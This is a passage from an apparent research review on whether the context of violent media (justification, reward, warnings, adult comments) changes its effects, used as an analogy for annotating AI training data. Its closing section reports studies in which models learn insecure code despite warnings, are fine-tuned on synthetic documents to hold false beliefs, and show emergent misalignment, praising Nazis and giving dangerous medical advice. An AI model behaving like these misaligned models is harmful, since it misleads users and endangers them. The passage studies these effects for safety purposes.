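Huesmann and colleagues questioned children years before the adult behaviour took place, so that behaviour cannot have caused the children's answers. Surveys that question people only once cannot rule out this kind of reverse causation. Anderson and colleagues therefore rank long-term studies above single surveys as evidence of cause. They still regard experiments as the firmest evidence, because random assignment prevents systematic differences between groups in neighbourhood, temperament and anything else a researcher has failed to measure.

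Even if a child's belief did cause later aggression, it would not follow that the belief made violent television more harmful. A simple equation separates these claims. Let $V$ be how much violence a child watches and $R$ how realistic the child thinks it is, each measured in standard deviations from the average. Then

$$\text{adult aggression} = b_0 + b_1 V + b_2 R + b_3 VR + \text{controls}.$$

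One more unit of viewing raises predicted aggression by $b_1 + b_3 R$, so perceived realism moderates the link between viewing and aggression only if $b_3$ differs from zero. If $b_3$ is zero and $b_2$ is positive, children who find television lifelike grow up more aggressive, but by the same amount whether they watch a lot of violence or very little.

Suppose, with invented figures, that $b_1$ is 0.2. If $b_3$ is zero, cutting a child's viewing by one unit lowers predicted aggression by 0.2, regardless of perceived realism. If $b_3$ is 0.1, the same cut lowers it by 0.3 for a child one unit above average in perceived realism, but by only 0.1 for a child one unit below. A parent deciding which child's viewing to restrict would want to know which value of $b_3$ is closer to the truth.

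The main finding, that perceived realism and identification predict later aggression, concerns $b_2$. We would see the same result if $b_3$ were zero, so it cannot by itself confirm the National Television Violence Study's prediction.

Feshbach's experiment comes closer to testing for a moderator, because he assigned the belief at random and included children who had seen no violence. But the belief he assigned was that a particular riot was real, and he measured its effect only a few minutes later. To test the belief that Huesmann and colleagues measured, an experimenter could teach a random half of a group of children that television violence is nothing like real life, without changing how much they watch, and see whether the lesson helped the heavy viewers most.

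## What pooled analyses and critics say about these features

Most of the experiments on contextual features were small. Geen and Stonner had ten men in each group and Lachlan had about 25, and with so few people an experimenter can easily miss a real difference or find a false one by chance. A meta-analysis reduces this problem by converting the results of many studies into effect sizes and averaging them. Mares (1996), in *Positive Effects of Television on Social Behavior*, points out that an analyst can also check how the effect size varies with the viewers' age, the type of study or the content of the programme.

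Checking whether content changes the effect size is a test for a moderator. Let $d_i$ be the effect size in study $i$, and let $J_i$ be 1 if the violence in that study's film was justified and 0 if it was not. The analyst fits

$$d_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 J_i + \text{error}_i.$$

If $\beta_1$ is reliably above zero, studies of justified violence found larger effects than studies of unjustified violence. If that holds across many films and several measures of aggression, the difference can't be due to something peculiar to *Champion*.

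The weakness is that experimenters weren't randomly assigned to use justified violence. If those who used it also tended to provoke their participants first, $\beta_1$ would include the effect of the provocation. Randomly assigning participants within a single experiment prevents this. An analyst could get both advantages by averaging the differences found in only those experiments that varied the feature, but for some features, such as the victim's pain, there are only a handful.

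### Averages for violence as a whole

Hearold (1986) reviewed 230 studies of television and social behaviour published before 1978. According to Mares, Hearold concluded that helpful behaviour on screen had stronger and longer-lasting effects than antisocial behaviour. Mares thought this plausible because adults usually thank or hug a child who copies a kind act, which fits Bandura's view that people copy what they expect to be rewarded for. But Hearold's average effects for helpful and antisocial behaviour cover different outcomes, and the helpful outcomes included buying books, so the difference does not show that context changes how often viewers copy a given act.

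Paik and Comstock (1994) pooled 217 studies published between 1957 and 1990. Anderson and colleagues give their averages as correlations.

| What the studies measured | Number of tests | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments, all outcomes | 432 | 0.38 |
| Experiments, physical violence against a person | 71 | 0.32 |
| Criminal violence against a person | 32 | 0.13 |
| Surveys, all aggressive behaviour | 410 | 0.19 |
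| Surveys, physical aggression against a person | 200 | 0.20 |

These averages compare violent programmes with non-violent ones, or heavy viewers of violence with light viewers, so they do not show which features matter most. Anderson and colleagues cite individual experiments on justification, reward and the victim's pain, but give no pooled figure for any of these features.

The pooled analyses do give results for age, and these show how comparisons between studies can mislead. Paik and Comstock found the largest effect in children under five, yet in experiments the effect was at least as large in university students as in children aged 6 to 11. Anderson and colleagues point out that researchers often measured behaviour in children but thoughts in students, so the comparison mixes up age with the type of measure. Comparing contextual features raises the same problem, because experimenters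 tested reward mainly on nursery-school children hitting dolls, and justification mainly on male students giving shocks. If the pooled effect of reward turned out to be larger, the difference might come from the participants or the measure of aggression.

Wood, Wong and Chachere (1991) looked only at experiments in which researchers watched children or teenagers interact freely after a violent or a control programme. Violent programmes increased aggression on average, but not in every experiment. There was only suggestive evidence about what changed the size of the effect, which was marginally stronger in laboratories than elsewhere, and among ordinary children than among emotionally disturbed ones. Both differences concern the viewers or the experimental setting, which a film-maker cannot change.

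Sherry (2001), in *The Effects of Violent Video Games on Aggression*, found a smaller effect for violent games than earlier analysts had found for television, and the effect varied with the type of violence in the game. It was also smaller in studies with longer playing times. This fits short-lived excitement better than steady learning, because if players were learning to be aggressive, more play should have had more effect. But the studies with long sessions may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

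### Comstock and Paik's four dimensions

George Comstock and Haejung Paik also summarised the research on portrayals in a 1991 book. *Television Violence and Behavior*, a 1993 research digest reprinted by Sound Vision, lists eleven features that Comstock and Paik thought might increase a portrayal's influence. They grouped these features and the viewer's mood into four dimensions.

| Dimension | What should increase the influence of violence |
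|---|---|
| Efficacy | The attacker gains a reward or escapes punishment |
| Normativeness | The violence is justified, physical and intended to hurt, and has no disturbing consequences |
| Pertinence | The scene has details in common with the viewer's life, the attacker resembles the viewer, and there is no humorous violence |
| Susceptibility | The viewer enjoys the violence or is angry or frustrated, and nobody criticises the violence |

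Efficacy and normativeness largely overlap with the National Television Violence Study's predictions about reward, punishment, justification and pain, but the two lists conflict on humour. The study predicted that humour makes viewers more likely to learn aggression, whereas Comstock and Paik thought that violence has more influence when no light-hearted violence interrupts it. Both could be right if a joke makes a single punch look harmless but a comic interlude breaks the tension of a serious fight. More likely, there were too few experiments to show even whether humour strengthens or weakens the effect of violence.

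Pertinence does not always predict imitation. Anderson and colleagues cite a 1973 experiment by Neely, Hechel and Leichtman in which African American children imitated White male actors more than African American ones, and they suggest that an attacker's power and charisma may matter more than his resemblance to the viewer.

Susceptibility mostly describes the viewer. It helps to explain why so many experimenters insulted their participants before showing them a film, but a broadcaster cannot control an audience's mood. The only part of it that a programme-maker could change is the absence of criticism.

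Advice to governments has long drawn on Comstock and Paik's list. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *The portrayal of violence in the media* cites it in support of a similar list, which also begins with attackers who gain rewards or go unpunished. Agreement among such lists adds little evidence, because their compilers were largely summarising the same experiments.

### If the main effect is an artefact

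All of this assumes that violent programmes make viewers more aggressive. The psychologist Jonathan Freedman suspects that young participants in the experiments do what they think the researcher wants. *A Review of Research on the Impact of Violence in Entertainment Media* reports that he also argues violent films may raise aggression simply because they are more exciting than the quiet films shown to control groups. Either explanation could account for the results without participants learning anything from the violence.

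Ferguson and Kilburn (2009), in *The Public Health Risks of Media Violence*, argued that the pooled figures were too high because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, a tendency called publication bias. They also found larger effects in studies with poor measures of aggression. After they corrected for publication bias, the average correlation was 0.08, meaning exposure to violent media accounted for less than 1% of the differences in aggression.

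Psychiatric Times' *New evidence suggests media violence effects may be minimal* adds that researchers often lacked a standard way to score aggression. In a noise-blast test, for example, a researcher could score loudness, length, or a combination of the two, and might choose whichever showed an effect. The article also compares the field with social priming, the study of how small cues unconsciously affect behavior. Many well-known priming experiments have been hard to repeat.

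Context could matter even if the average effect of violence were near zero, because violence could make viewers more aggressive in one context and less aggressive in another. Geen and Stonner's provoked and unprovoked students reacted in opposite ways to the same introductions. Such opposite effects alone would not support the idea of a high-risk portrayal, which requires some common kinds of violence to have an appreciable harmful effect.

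Smaller effects are also much harder to compare. Suppose that justified violence has twice the effect of unjustified violence, and that the average of the two equals the overall effect. With groups of equal size, a correlation $r$ converts to Cohen's $d$ by

$$d = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}.$$

Paik and Comstock's correlation of 0.38 gives a $d$ of about 0.82, so justified violence would have an effect of about 1.10 and unjustified violence about 0.55. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap $g$, an experimenter needs roughly $16/g^2$ people in each group, or about 53 for this gap of 0.55. Ferguson and Kilburn's correlation of 0.08 gives a $d$ of about 0.16 and a gap of only 0.107, which would require about 1,400 people in each group. None of the experiments on contextual features came close to that. If Ferguson and Kilburn are right, experiments with 10 or 25 people in a group could hardly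 have detected a true difference of this kind, and many of the reported differences would have been due to chance.

Of Freedman's two explanations, excitement is less of a problem for experiments on features when everyone watches the same fight, as in the *Champion* experiments. Guessing what the experimenter wants may be a bigger problem. A student who hears that the losing boxer deserved his beating, and then gets a chance to punish someone who has just annoyed him, has a strong hint that the experimenter expects him to do it. The few sentences introducing the film also look a lot like the cues in priming experiments.

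### The reply

Anderson and colleagues considered the debate over whether media violence causes aggression "essentially over". To answer the argument that excitement explains the effect, they cite experiments in which researchers tested ten video games and chose a violent and a non-violent one that players found about equally arousing, difficult and frustrating. The violent game still increased aggression, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.19. To answer the argument that participants merely oblige the experimenter, they cite experiments on ordinary play. In one, boys watched a film and then played floor hockey while observers who did not know which film they had seen counted the fouls. The evidence here was mixed, because the effect was clearest among boys who were already aggressive and saw a walkie-talkie like the one in the violent film.

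Craig Anderson's team also addressed the complaint about poor methods in a meta-analysis of video game studies. The team separated the studies that had none of nine possible flaws from the rest, and found larger effects in the better studies, averaging 0.27 for aggressive behaviour. If poor methods had inflated the effect, the better studies should have found smaller ones. This is a good but limited reply, because the team chose the list of flaws itself and publication bias can affect well-designed studies too.

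Milavsky and colleagues, working for the broadcaster NBC, followed children in two Midwestern cities for up to three years. Among primary-school boys, 12 of 15 correlations between viewing and later aggression were positive, but only two were statistically significant, and the team concluded that the results did not support a causal effect. Defenders of the effect emphasised that nearly all the correlations were positive. Fifteen coin tosses would produce 12 or more heads less than 2% of the time, but these correlations were not independent, because they came from the same children over overlapping periods. Anderson and colleagues add that Milavsky's team excluded a quarter of the boys, many of them among the most aggressive, because their reports of what they watched seemed unreliable.

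Larger meta-analyses followed. Bushman and Huesmann (2006), in *Short-term and long-term effects of violent media on aggression in children and adults*, predicted that a single exposure would affect adults more, because they already have more aggressive ideas to bring to mind, and that repeated exposure would affect children more, because they are still learning. The pooled studies supported both. Attachment Parenting International's *Exposure to media violence* quotes average effect sizes from more than 400 studies: 0.19 for aggressive behaviour, 0.18 for aggressive thoughts and 0.27 for angry feelings. *Violent Media and Hostile Appraisals* found a similar average of 0.20 in 37 studies of whether people interpret others' actions as hostile, with no sign of publication bias. Hostile interpretations are not aggressive acts, so this is only indirect evidence about behaviour.

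Much of the remaining dispute concerns which figure to pool. Ferguson's 2015 meta-analysis of children's video games used partial effect sizes, meaning associations that remain after researchers control for other influences, such as the child's family. *The Limited Informativeness of Meta-Analyses of Media Effects* (2015), a commentary in the same journal, called this choice unjustified on methodological and theoretical grounds. Effect sizes can mislead with or without such controls. If violent games make a boy think fighting is acceptable and he then fights more, controlling for his attitude removes part of the effect. But if neglectful parents both let a boy play violent games and make him aggressive, failing to control for parenting exaggerates the effect.

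By 2018 the two sides had similar estimates but disagreed about what they meant. Prescott, Sargent and Hull pooled long-term studies of violent games and, with controls, found an association of about 0.08, which they considered meaningful. Ferguson and Kilburn's corrected average was almost the same, but they thought it gave little support for an effect. Anderson and colleagues had already argued that small effects can matter, noting that researchers stopped a major trial of aspirin early because the drug prevented heart attacks so well, although it explained only about 0.1% of the variation. This comparison is too favorable to the media research, because heart attacks are the outcome doctors want to prevent, whereas a noise blast is a substitute for violence.

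The most reasonable reading is that violent media do increase aggression somewhat, but by much less than the 0.38 that Paik and Comstock found in experiments. Contextual features could still matter when the main effect is that small, but small experiments on them are then poor evidence.

Even researchers who were sure of the main effect thought there was too little research on features. Anderson and colleagues suggested that producers might alter violent scenes to make them less harmful, but said this would need "a much more systematic research base" on which moderators matter most. Five years later, Feshbach and Tangney (2008), in *Television Viewing and Aggression*, still found a "dearth of research" on what strengthens, weakens or reverses the effect. They blamed the field's preoccupation with the policy question of whether television violence is harmful at all. In their own correlational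 data on primary-school children, watching more violence was associated with worse social behaviour and lower scores on cognitive measures among White boys, White girls and African American girls, but the pattern among African American boys was very different, which an average across all the children could hide.

### How strong the evidence is for each feature

The ranking below gives the most weight to experiments that changed one feature while keeping the violence the same, and then to whether other researchers got the same result.

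| Feature | Strength of evidence | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and punishment | Fairly strong | Most of the evidence comes from small children and dolls |
| Realism | Moderate | Experimenters mainly tested whether viewers believed the footage was real |
| Justified violence | Moderate for provoked viewers, weak for others | Unprovoked students reacted differently |
| Conventional weapons | Weak for films | The main experiments used weapons in the room |
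| Attractive perpetrator | Weak | Likeable attackers usually also had a good cause |
| Signs of pain and harm | Weak | The experiments are few, and some are unpublished |
| Graphic violence | Very weak | Gore is hard to separate from signs of pain |
| Humour | Very weak | Reviewers disagree even about the direction |

Reward and punishment come first because the same result held for both children and adults, and because Bandura's offer of treats showed that punishment had affected what children did more than what they had learnt. The evidence is good only for the difference between rewarded and punished violence. The claim that unpunished violence is nearly as risky as rewarded violence depends heavily on one 1965 experiment.

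The evidence for realism is about as strong as the evidence for justification. More researchers tested justification, but their results depended on whether someone had just provoked the viewer, and video game players who fought to protect a friend showed no clear increase in aggression. The experiments on realism were fewer but more consistent, though they support only the narrow prediction that people react more aggressively to violence they believe is real.

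The attractive perpetrator's low position in the table is the most surprising, given how much the idea of a high-risk portrayal relies on this feature. It ranks low more because suitable experiments are lacking than because evidence contradicts the prediction. Lachlan separated the attacker's character from his motive but did not measure aggression. An experiment that also separated the two, then measured how aggressively provoked and unprovoked viewers behaved, could move this feature far up or down the table.

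## Experiments that re-edited violent scenes or added comments and warnings

An editor can recut a violent programme to change the attacker's motive or the outcome, or a parent or broadcaster can leave it as it is and add a comment or a warning. These measures correspond to rewriting and annotating the text that trains language models. Anderson and colleagues were somewhat surprised that researchers had so rarely tested such measures, since the field had spent decades establishing that media violence does harm and working out why.

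### One programme in four versions

Leifer and Roberts ran four experiments for the Surgeon General's advisory committee. The first showed that young children understand little of a violent story. In the second, they edited a television programme into four versions, combining good or bad motives for the violence with good or bad consequences. The viewers were 62 preschool children, 40 fifth-graders (aged about 10) and 30 twelfth-graders (aged about 17).

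Each child saw one version, then answered questions about why the characters had been violent and what resulted. The children also said what they would do in various quarrels. In one, an angry child comes up to them in the street and hits them. They could choose to hit back, call the other child stupid, walk away or tell a grown-up. Leifer and Roberts wrote one questionnaire for children up to age ten and another for older ones.

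The older children understood the motives and consequences better than the younger ones. But neither this experiment nor the two that followed gave much evidence that motives or consequences changed how aggressively children said they would react.

Perhaps many of the children never noticed the change. In the first experiment, most kindergarten children had seemed to see each violent act as an isolated event, and giving a villain a worse motive would not affect a four-year-old who can't say what the motive was.

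This can't explain the result for the twelfth-graders, whose age group had understood almost everything. But there were only 30 of them, so if the versions were evenly split, about 15 saw good motives and 15 saw bad ones. By the earlier $16/g^2$ rule, groups of 15 are only large enough to reliably detect a gap of about one standard deviation or more. The average effect of violence itself in Paik and Comstock's experiments was smaller than that.

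The full sample is more informative, but it has a different problem. With 66 children on each side, it could reveal a gap of about 0.49. Suppose that the change of motive produced a gap of 0.55 among the 70 older children and none among the preschoolers. The average gap would then be

$$0.55 \times \frac{70}{132} \approx 0.29,$$

and detecting it would take about 190 children on each side. The experiment therefore counts against a large effect of motive at all ages, but not against a moderate one among viewers old enough to follow the plot.

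The questionnaire was probably sensitive enough to detect some effects. In the first experiment, children who had watched the more violent programmes gave more aggressive answers, and the amount of violence was one of the best predictors of their scores. This is a problem for the idea that the way violence is shown matters as much as the amount, because children's answers to similar questions differed with the amount of violence but not with its context. However, other differences between the programmes may also have affected the answers. Leifer and Roberts used two programmes for each age range, and a pair such as *Batman* and *Rocket Robin Hood* differed in much more than the amount of violence.

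In the third experiment, 160 children from the fourth, seventh and tenth grades watched one of two versions of a film, one of which made the aggression seem less justified. The fourth experiment, with 349 children from the third, sixth and tenth grades, tested whether the time between showing the attacker's motives and showing the consequences matters. The lack of a clear effect is somewhat more convincing because these samples were larger.

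In Gordon's experiment with the beaten sheriff, re-editing also had no clear effect. The boys had noticed the edit, so failure to notice an edit cannot explain every such result.

The boxing experiments and Feshbach's riot film were more encouraging. They changed only the introduction, which is closer to annotation than to rewriting. A spoken introduction to a boxing match gives viewers the motive just before the fight, so they don't have to work it out from the plot. That may be why it had more effect than recutting a programme. But students in the boxing experiments had a chance to punish a man who had just given them shocks, while Leifer and Roberts asked children about imaginary quarrels. The difference in results could come entirely from the measure of aggression rather than from how the experimenters changed the context.

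### Comments from an adult

The introductions to *Champion* supplied facts about the fight, but an adult watching television with a child is more likely to offer an opinion. Hicks (1968) had an adult watch filmed aggression with each child and praise it, condemn it or say nothing. Anderson and colleagues report that, straight afterwards, children behaved less aggressively if the adult had criticised the violence than if the adult had said nothing, and more aggressively if the adult had praised it. The comments affected imitation only when the adult stayed in the room while the child played.

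This suggests that the children had learnt what this adult would tolerate, not that the behaviour was wrong. Walters and Parke similarly suggested that a child who sees a rule-breaker punished or ignored mainly learns what is allowed in a particular place. On both accounts, the child's restraint should disappear when the situation changes.

A thesis by De Rath gives some reason to think the restraint can extend a little further. During a film of aggression, an adult told some of the children not to behave like the person in it. After a mild frustration, the children played with dolls. For half of them, the adult in the room was a neutral person who had not frustrated them. Children who had heard the prohibition imitated much less of the aggression, even with the neutral adult, so their restraint was not limited to one person. But an adult was still present, and a child who has just heard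 one adult forbid something may reasonably expect another to object as well.

De Rath's adult also gave an order rather than a comment. A comment such as "that was cruel" gives the child a reason and leaves the child to draw the conclusion. An order such as "don't do that" tells the child how to behave without giving a reason, so a child might obey it and still think the attack was a good idea.

Critical comments about the violence can affect more than imitation. Corder-Bolz (1980) found that children expressed less aggressive attitudes after a violent programme if someone watching with them had criticised the violence. Horton and Santogrossi (1978) found that children who heard critical comments during a violent programme were quicker to tell an adult that other children were fighting. Being slow to get help would be a sign of desensitization, so comments may reduce that too.

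Parents who watch violent television with their children and say nothing may have a worse effect than parents who don't watch with them. Nathanson (1999) found that children whose parents criticised violent television or restricted it had less aggressive attitudes and thought violent programmes less important. Children whose parents watched with them in silence had more aggressive attitudes than usual. A child might well take a parent's silence for approval. However, Nathanson did not assign parents to speak or keep quiet. Parents who watch a brutal fight in silence may also be more relaxed about fighting in general, and their children could have picked up that attitude away from the television.

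Parents' comments also had a practical limit, because parents could comment only when they were watching too. Surveys in 1971 found that children controlled the television set through the early evening in the great majority of families, and that parents had little influence over what their children watched.

### Thinking about the victim

In *Reducing the aggression-promoting effect of violent cartoons by increasing children's fictional involvement*, Nathanson and Cantor (2000) showed a violent cartoon to children from the second to the sixth grade and asked some of them to think about the victim's feelings as they watched. The request did not forbid or condemn the violence. The experiment included 351 children, more than most research on contextual features. Boys who saw the cartoon without the request gave more aggressive answers afterwards than boys who had not seen it, but boys who were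 asked to think about the victim did not.

Asking the children to think about the victim's feelings partly substituted for re-editing the cartoon. Cartoon victims rarely seem to suffer, and this one still bounced back as before, but the children now had a reason to imagine that he was hurt. The result gives some support to the National Television Violence Study's prediction that signs of pain discourage imitation, which otherwise rests on a handful of experiments. The test is indirect, because a child asked to imagine pain may react differently from one who sees it. Children who have just heard an adult ask about the victim's feelings can also guess which answers the adult would like.

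The National Television Violence Study predicted that viewers become more afraid when they like the victim, so the same request might make a child less willing to hit people but more worried about being hit. A realistic crime series might frighten a ten-year-old, though a harmless cartoon is unlikely to.

Other adults try to protect children by explaining that the violence is not real. In *Factual and Evaluative Approaches to Modifying Children's Responses to Violent Television* (2004), Nathanson compared comments about how programmes are made with comments that criticised the violent characters. The criticism worked better, especially with younger children, and the factual comments did little good. This is evidence against the idea that television violence is harmful mainly because children believe it is real, since explaining how it is faked should then have helped.

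*Media and Violence* (2003), a review of ways to reduce these effects, concluded that adults' comments before or during a programme can weaken its influence on children's aggression "under some circumstances". The effect of a comment seems to depend on who makes it, what it is about and whether the adult stays.

### Lessons that last longer than the programme

Most experimenters measured the effect of a parent's brief comment within minutes. Anderson and colleagues describe two attempts by Huesmann and colleagues (1983) to produce a lasting change in children aged seven and eight. The first, a course of lessons about television and realism, changed neither the children's attitudes nor their behaviour.

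The following year, Huesmann's team tried a different approach with the same children. Each child wrote a persuasive essay on why imitating television violence is bad and how television differs from real life, then presented it on videotape, supposedly to help other children whom television had fooled or harmed. Four months later, classmates rated the children as more aggressive than before, which is normal at that age, but the increase was significantly smaller than in a randomly chosen comparison group that had done an unrelated activity.

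The second attempt included much the same message about realism as the first, so the message alone probably doesn't explain why it worked. The children had to come up with the arguments themselves and publicly put their names to them. However, they had also taken the earlier lessons, and the essays might have had less effect without them. Children who wrote the essays became more inclined to think that television violence does not reflect real life, which is some evidence about the role of perceived realism. But they also came to see television violence as more harmful, so the drop in perceived realism may not be what restrained them.

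Linz, Fuson and Donnerstein (1990) used a similar method with male university students. Two groups watched educational films about sexual violence and then wrote essays, one about myths of sexual violence and the other criticising television for misrepresenting life. They read their essays out on camera and watched the recordings. Both groups later held a rape victim in a mock trial less responsible than did men who had seen a neutral video or none. This shows that the method can change adults' judgements, but not that it changes their behaviour.

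Ordinary media literacy lessons, which teach children to analyse what they watch, have less support. Anderson and colleagues saw little reason to expect them to work, because a child can understand how a programme persuades people and still admire its hero.

A larger project by Robinson and colleagues (2001) did reduce aggression, but it provides little evidence about context. The researchers chose one of two similar primary schools at random and gave its pupils 18 lessons over six months. The pupils then tried to go ten days without television, films or video games, and afterwards to keep to seven hours a week. By April, classmates rated these pupils as less aggressive than pupils at the other school, after adjustment for their scores in September, and observers heard less verbal aggression in the playground. Observers also saw less physical aggression there, and parents reported less aggression,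 but those differences could have been due to chance. Because each group was a single school, anything else that happened at either school that year could have affected the result. The programme may also have worked by reducing how much violence children saw, without changing how they reacted to it.

### Ratings and warnings

A printed warning before a programme seems to be the simplest form of annotation. Researchers mostly tested whether these warnings affect whether people want to watch, not whether they make those who do watch less likely to imitate the violence.

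Joanne Cantor's team at the University of Wisconsin, part of the National Television Violence Study, varied the ratings and warnings on programmes and had children choose which to watch. Parental discretion warnings and restrictive film ratings made programmes more attractive to boys, particularly older boys. A plain statement that a programme contained violence did not have the same effect. The older boys seem to have wanted to watch programmes that adults considered unsuitable for them.

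Bushman and Stack (1996) tested whether warning labels attract people to violent programmes (the "forbidden fruit" effect) or put them off (the "tainted fruit" effect). People read descriptions of programmes, some with warning labels, and rated how much they would like to see them. Warnings made violent programmes more appealing. Labels that only described the content did not.

These results don't show that a warning makes the violence itself more harmful. The total harm depends on how many people watch and on how much each of them is affected:

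$$\text{total effect} = \text{number of viewers} \times \text{average effect on each}.$$

A warning can increase the total harm a program does, even if it reduces the effect on each viewer, by attracting more viewers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a warning attracts 20% more viewers but reduces the effect on each by 10%. The total effect is then $1.2 \times 0.9 = 1.08$ times what it was. The experiments on ratings estimate only the number of viewers. Warnings in training text can't increase a language model's exposure in this way, because a developer decides what the model trains on.

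*The Effects of Verbal Warning on Imitated Aggression*, a thesis, describes one of the rarer experiments that measured imitation. Primary-school children watched a non-aggressive film, an aggressive film, or an aggressive film with a spoken warning not to copy it. Observers then recorded how all the children behaved in the same setting. Children imitated the aggression they had seen, and the warning reduced this. It seemed to work better for children at a higher level of cognitive development, but that difference was not statistically significant. As in De Rath's experiment, the warning was an instruction about how to behave. Broadcasters' notices usually warn only that violence is coming, so there is little reason to expect the same result from them.

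On this evidence, comments have reduced aggression more than re-editing has, mainly among children of primary-school age and younger, and mainly when the adult criticised the violence, forbade it or drew attention to the victim. But researchers who tested comments often watched children play minutes later with an adult nearby, while Leifer and Roberts and Gordon asked children what they would do in a quarrel. A fair comparison would show one group a re-edited programme and another the original with an adult's comments, then observe both groups in the same playground without the adult.

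## Language models trained on harmful text with warnings or reasons attached

When adults commented on violent programmes, children imitated the violence less, at least for a few minutes with an adult nearby. The equivalent for language models is annotating the training text. Since 2025, researchers have tested warnings that a passage is bad or false, and reasons that make a bad example look acceptable.

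### Insecure code marked "do not use"

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, tested warnings on code with security holes, such as a database query that lets an attacker read other people's records. Enkhbayar fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on clean code mixed with different kinds of other material. One copy was trained on insecure code presented as correct, and another on insecure code wrapped in warnings such as "DO NOT USE" and "INSECURE". Other copies were trained on prose explanations of the security holes that contained no code, or only on indirect references to them, such as news stories about data breaches. Enkhbayar then asked each copy for new functions, such as login checks, that could be written safely or unsafely.

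| Training material | Outputs with insecure code | Outputs with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 16.7% | 0% |
| Insecure code, given plainly | 83.3% | 0% |
| Insecure code with warnings | 76.7% | 100% |
| Prose about security holes | 33.3% | 12% |
| Indirect references | 23.3% | 0% |
| Extra secure code | 10.0% | 0% |

The warnings clearly failed to stop the model from learning to write insecure code. It is harder to say whether they helped a little. Enkhbayar correctly calls 76.7% and 83.3% "statistically indistinguishable", but this doesn't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that models learn the content at "equivalent" rates with and without warnings. In a small experiment, a difference can fall short of significance even when the warnings have an effect.

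Enkhbayar does not give the number of outputs. The smallest number that fits all the rates of insecure code is 30 per copy, which would make the two main results 25 and 23. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, in percentage points, would then be

$$6.7 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{83.3 \times 16.7 + 76.7 \times 23.3}{30}} \approx 6.7 \pm 20.2.$$

The result would therefore be consistent with the warning cutting insecure code by as much as 27 percentage points or increasing it by as much as 13. The 12% in the last column can't come from 30 outputs, because no whole number out of 30 rounds to 12%, but it could come from 60. With 60 outputs, the range would run from a cut of 21 points to an increase of 8. Narrowing the margin to five points either way would take about 490 outputs from each copy.

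The lower rates for prose and indirect references are also less informative than they look. If there were 30 outputs, prose about security holes raised the number containing insecure code from five to ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These two conditions also removed the code, so they test the effect of removing the harmful act rather than changing its context.

The most revealing result is that every output from the copy trained on warnings contained a warning. A model trained to predict a whole document learns to write all of it, including the label. Let $w$ stand for writing the warning and $c$ for writing insecure code. Then

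$$p(c) = p(w)\,p(c \mid w) + \bigl(1 - p(w)\bigr)\,p(c \mid \text{no } w).$$

Because $p(w)$ was 1 in the test, the second term disappears, and the 76.7% covers only what the model writes alongside a warning. How often it would write insecure code without a warning is unknown. A programmer who asks for a login check and gets insecure code labelled "DO NOT USE" has at least been alerted, so this is a milder failure than the same code with no label. But nearly a quarter of the outputs carried the label without containing insecure code, so the label was a poor guide. This supports Enkhbayar's view that the model had copied a pattern without understanding the warning.

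Enkhbayar also looked for an explanation inside a model by splitting its internal activity into thousands of features. One feature linked to running code was about equally active whether or not insecure code came with a warning, and much weaker for secure code. Enkhbayar concluded that the model doesn't distinguish describing a security hole from creating one. But both contexts contained insecure code, so a feature that responds to such code should be active in both. The analysis also used a different model, Gemma-2-2B, so it can't directly explain what Llama did.

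### Documents labelled as false

A false claim is a cleaner test of a label than insecure code, because a reader who trusts the label should not believe the claim. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, each time on 40,000 invented documents supporting a single false claim, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. The 24 claims ranged from plausible ones, such as a golfer's refusal to join a new league, to egregious ones, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square.

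The researchers tested whether the model believed a claim by asking about it directly, giving the model tasks in which the claim mattered only indirectly, and challenging its answers. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F, for instance, might use that temperature when writing software for an oven. When the training text had no label, the resulting beliefs usually survived such challenges, except for the most absurd claims.

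The team then put a disclaimer at the top of every document, stating that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A stronger version also identified which parts were false. Both versions weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in plausible ones. When the researchers asked the model whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily picked out the disclaimer and recognised that the documents were false, but it did not use this ability to discount them during training.

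Nathanson's factual comments to children about how television violence is faked did little good either, although a child's aggression is only loosely comparable to a model's belief about cake.

Slocum and colleagues did find one method that prevented the model from believing the false facts. They turned the documents into conversations and told the model at the start of each that the facts were false but that it must pretend they were true. When they later removed this instruction, the model no longer expressed the false belief. Their explanation is that training changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary truthful behaviour.

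The format of the text also mattered. Telling the model to pretend within ordinary documents prevented belief in egregious claims but only partly prevented belief in others. A plain disclaimer in conversations helped only with egregious claims. Only the combination of a conversation and an instruction to pretend worked for both kinds of claim, and a warning on an ordinary web page has neither feature.

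Language models can fail to discount a source even when the warning is right in front of them. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested two models on multiple-choice questions with a hint from a source of stated reliability. If a source picks the right answer out of four with probability $r$, and otherwise picks a wrong one at random, its choice should multiply the odds of that option against any other by

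$$\frac{r}{(1-r)/3} = \frac{3r}{1-r}.$$

At 25% reliability this equals 1, so the hint should change nothing. At 0% it equals 0, so the model should rule the option out. Both models instead moved substantially towards the hinted answer in both cases. The hints were in prompts rather than training text, but this result makes it less surprising that a disclaimer has so little effect during training.

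### Labels for good and bad text

Labeling training text is an older idea. Korbak and colleagues, in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), tagged passages as good or bad during pretraining, then had the finished model continue from the good tag. The model still learns from the bad text, but it also learns which label goes with it. Unlike in Enkhbayar's experiment, the person using the model supplies the good tag, so the model does not have to choose a label itself.

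Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, point out that methods of this kind need someone to label desired and undesired outputs first. Their own method needs only a description of the unwanted behaviour. Later work on pretraining, including *Safety Pretraining*, has combined tags with rewriting. Research on fine-tuning has mostly moved from marking bad examples as bad to giving the model a reason for them.

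### Insecure code requested for a class

The idea of attaching reasons to harmful training text came from a control experiment in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). In the main experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on conversations in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Some praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow fault leads to bad behaviour in general.

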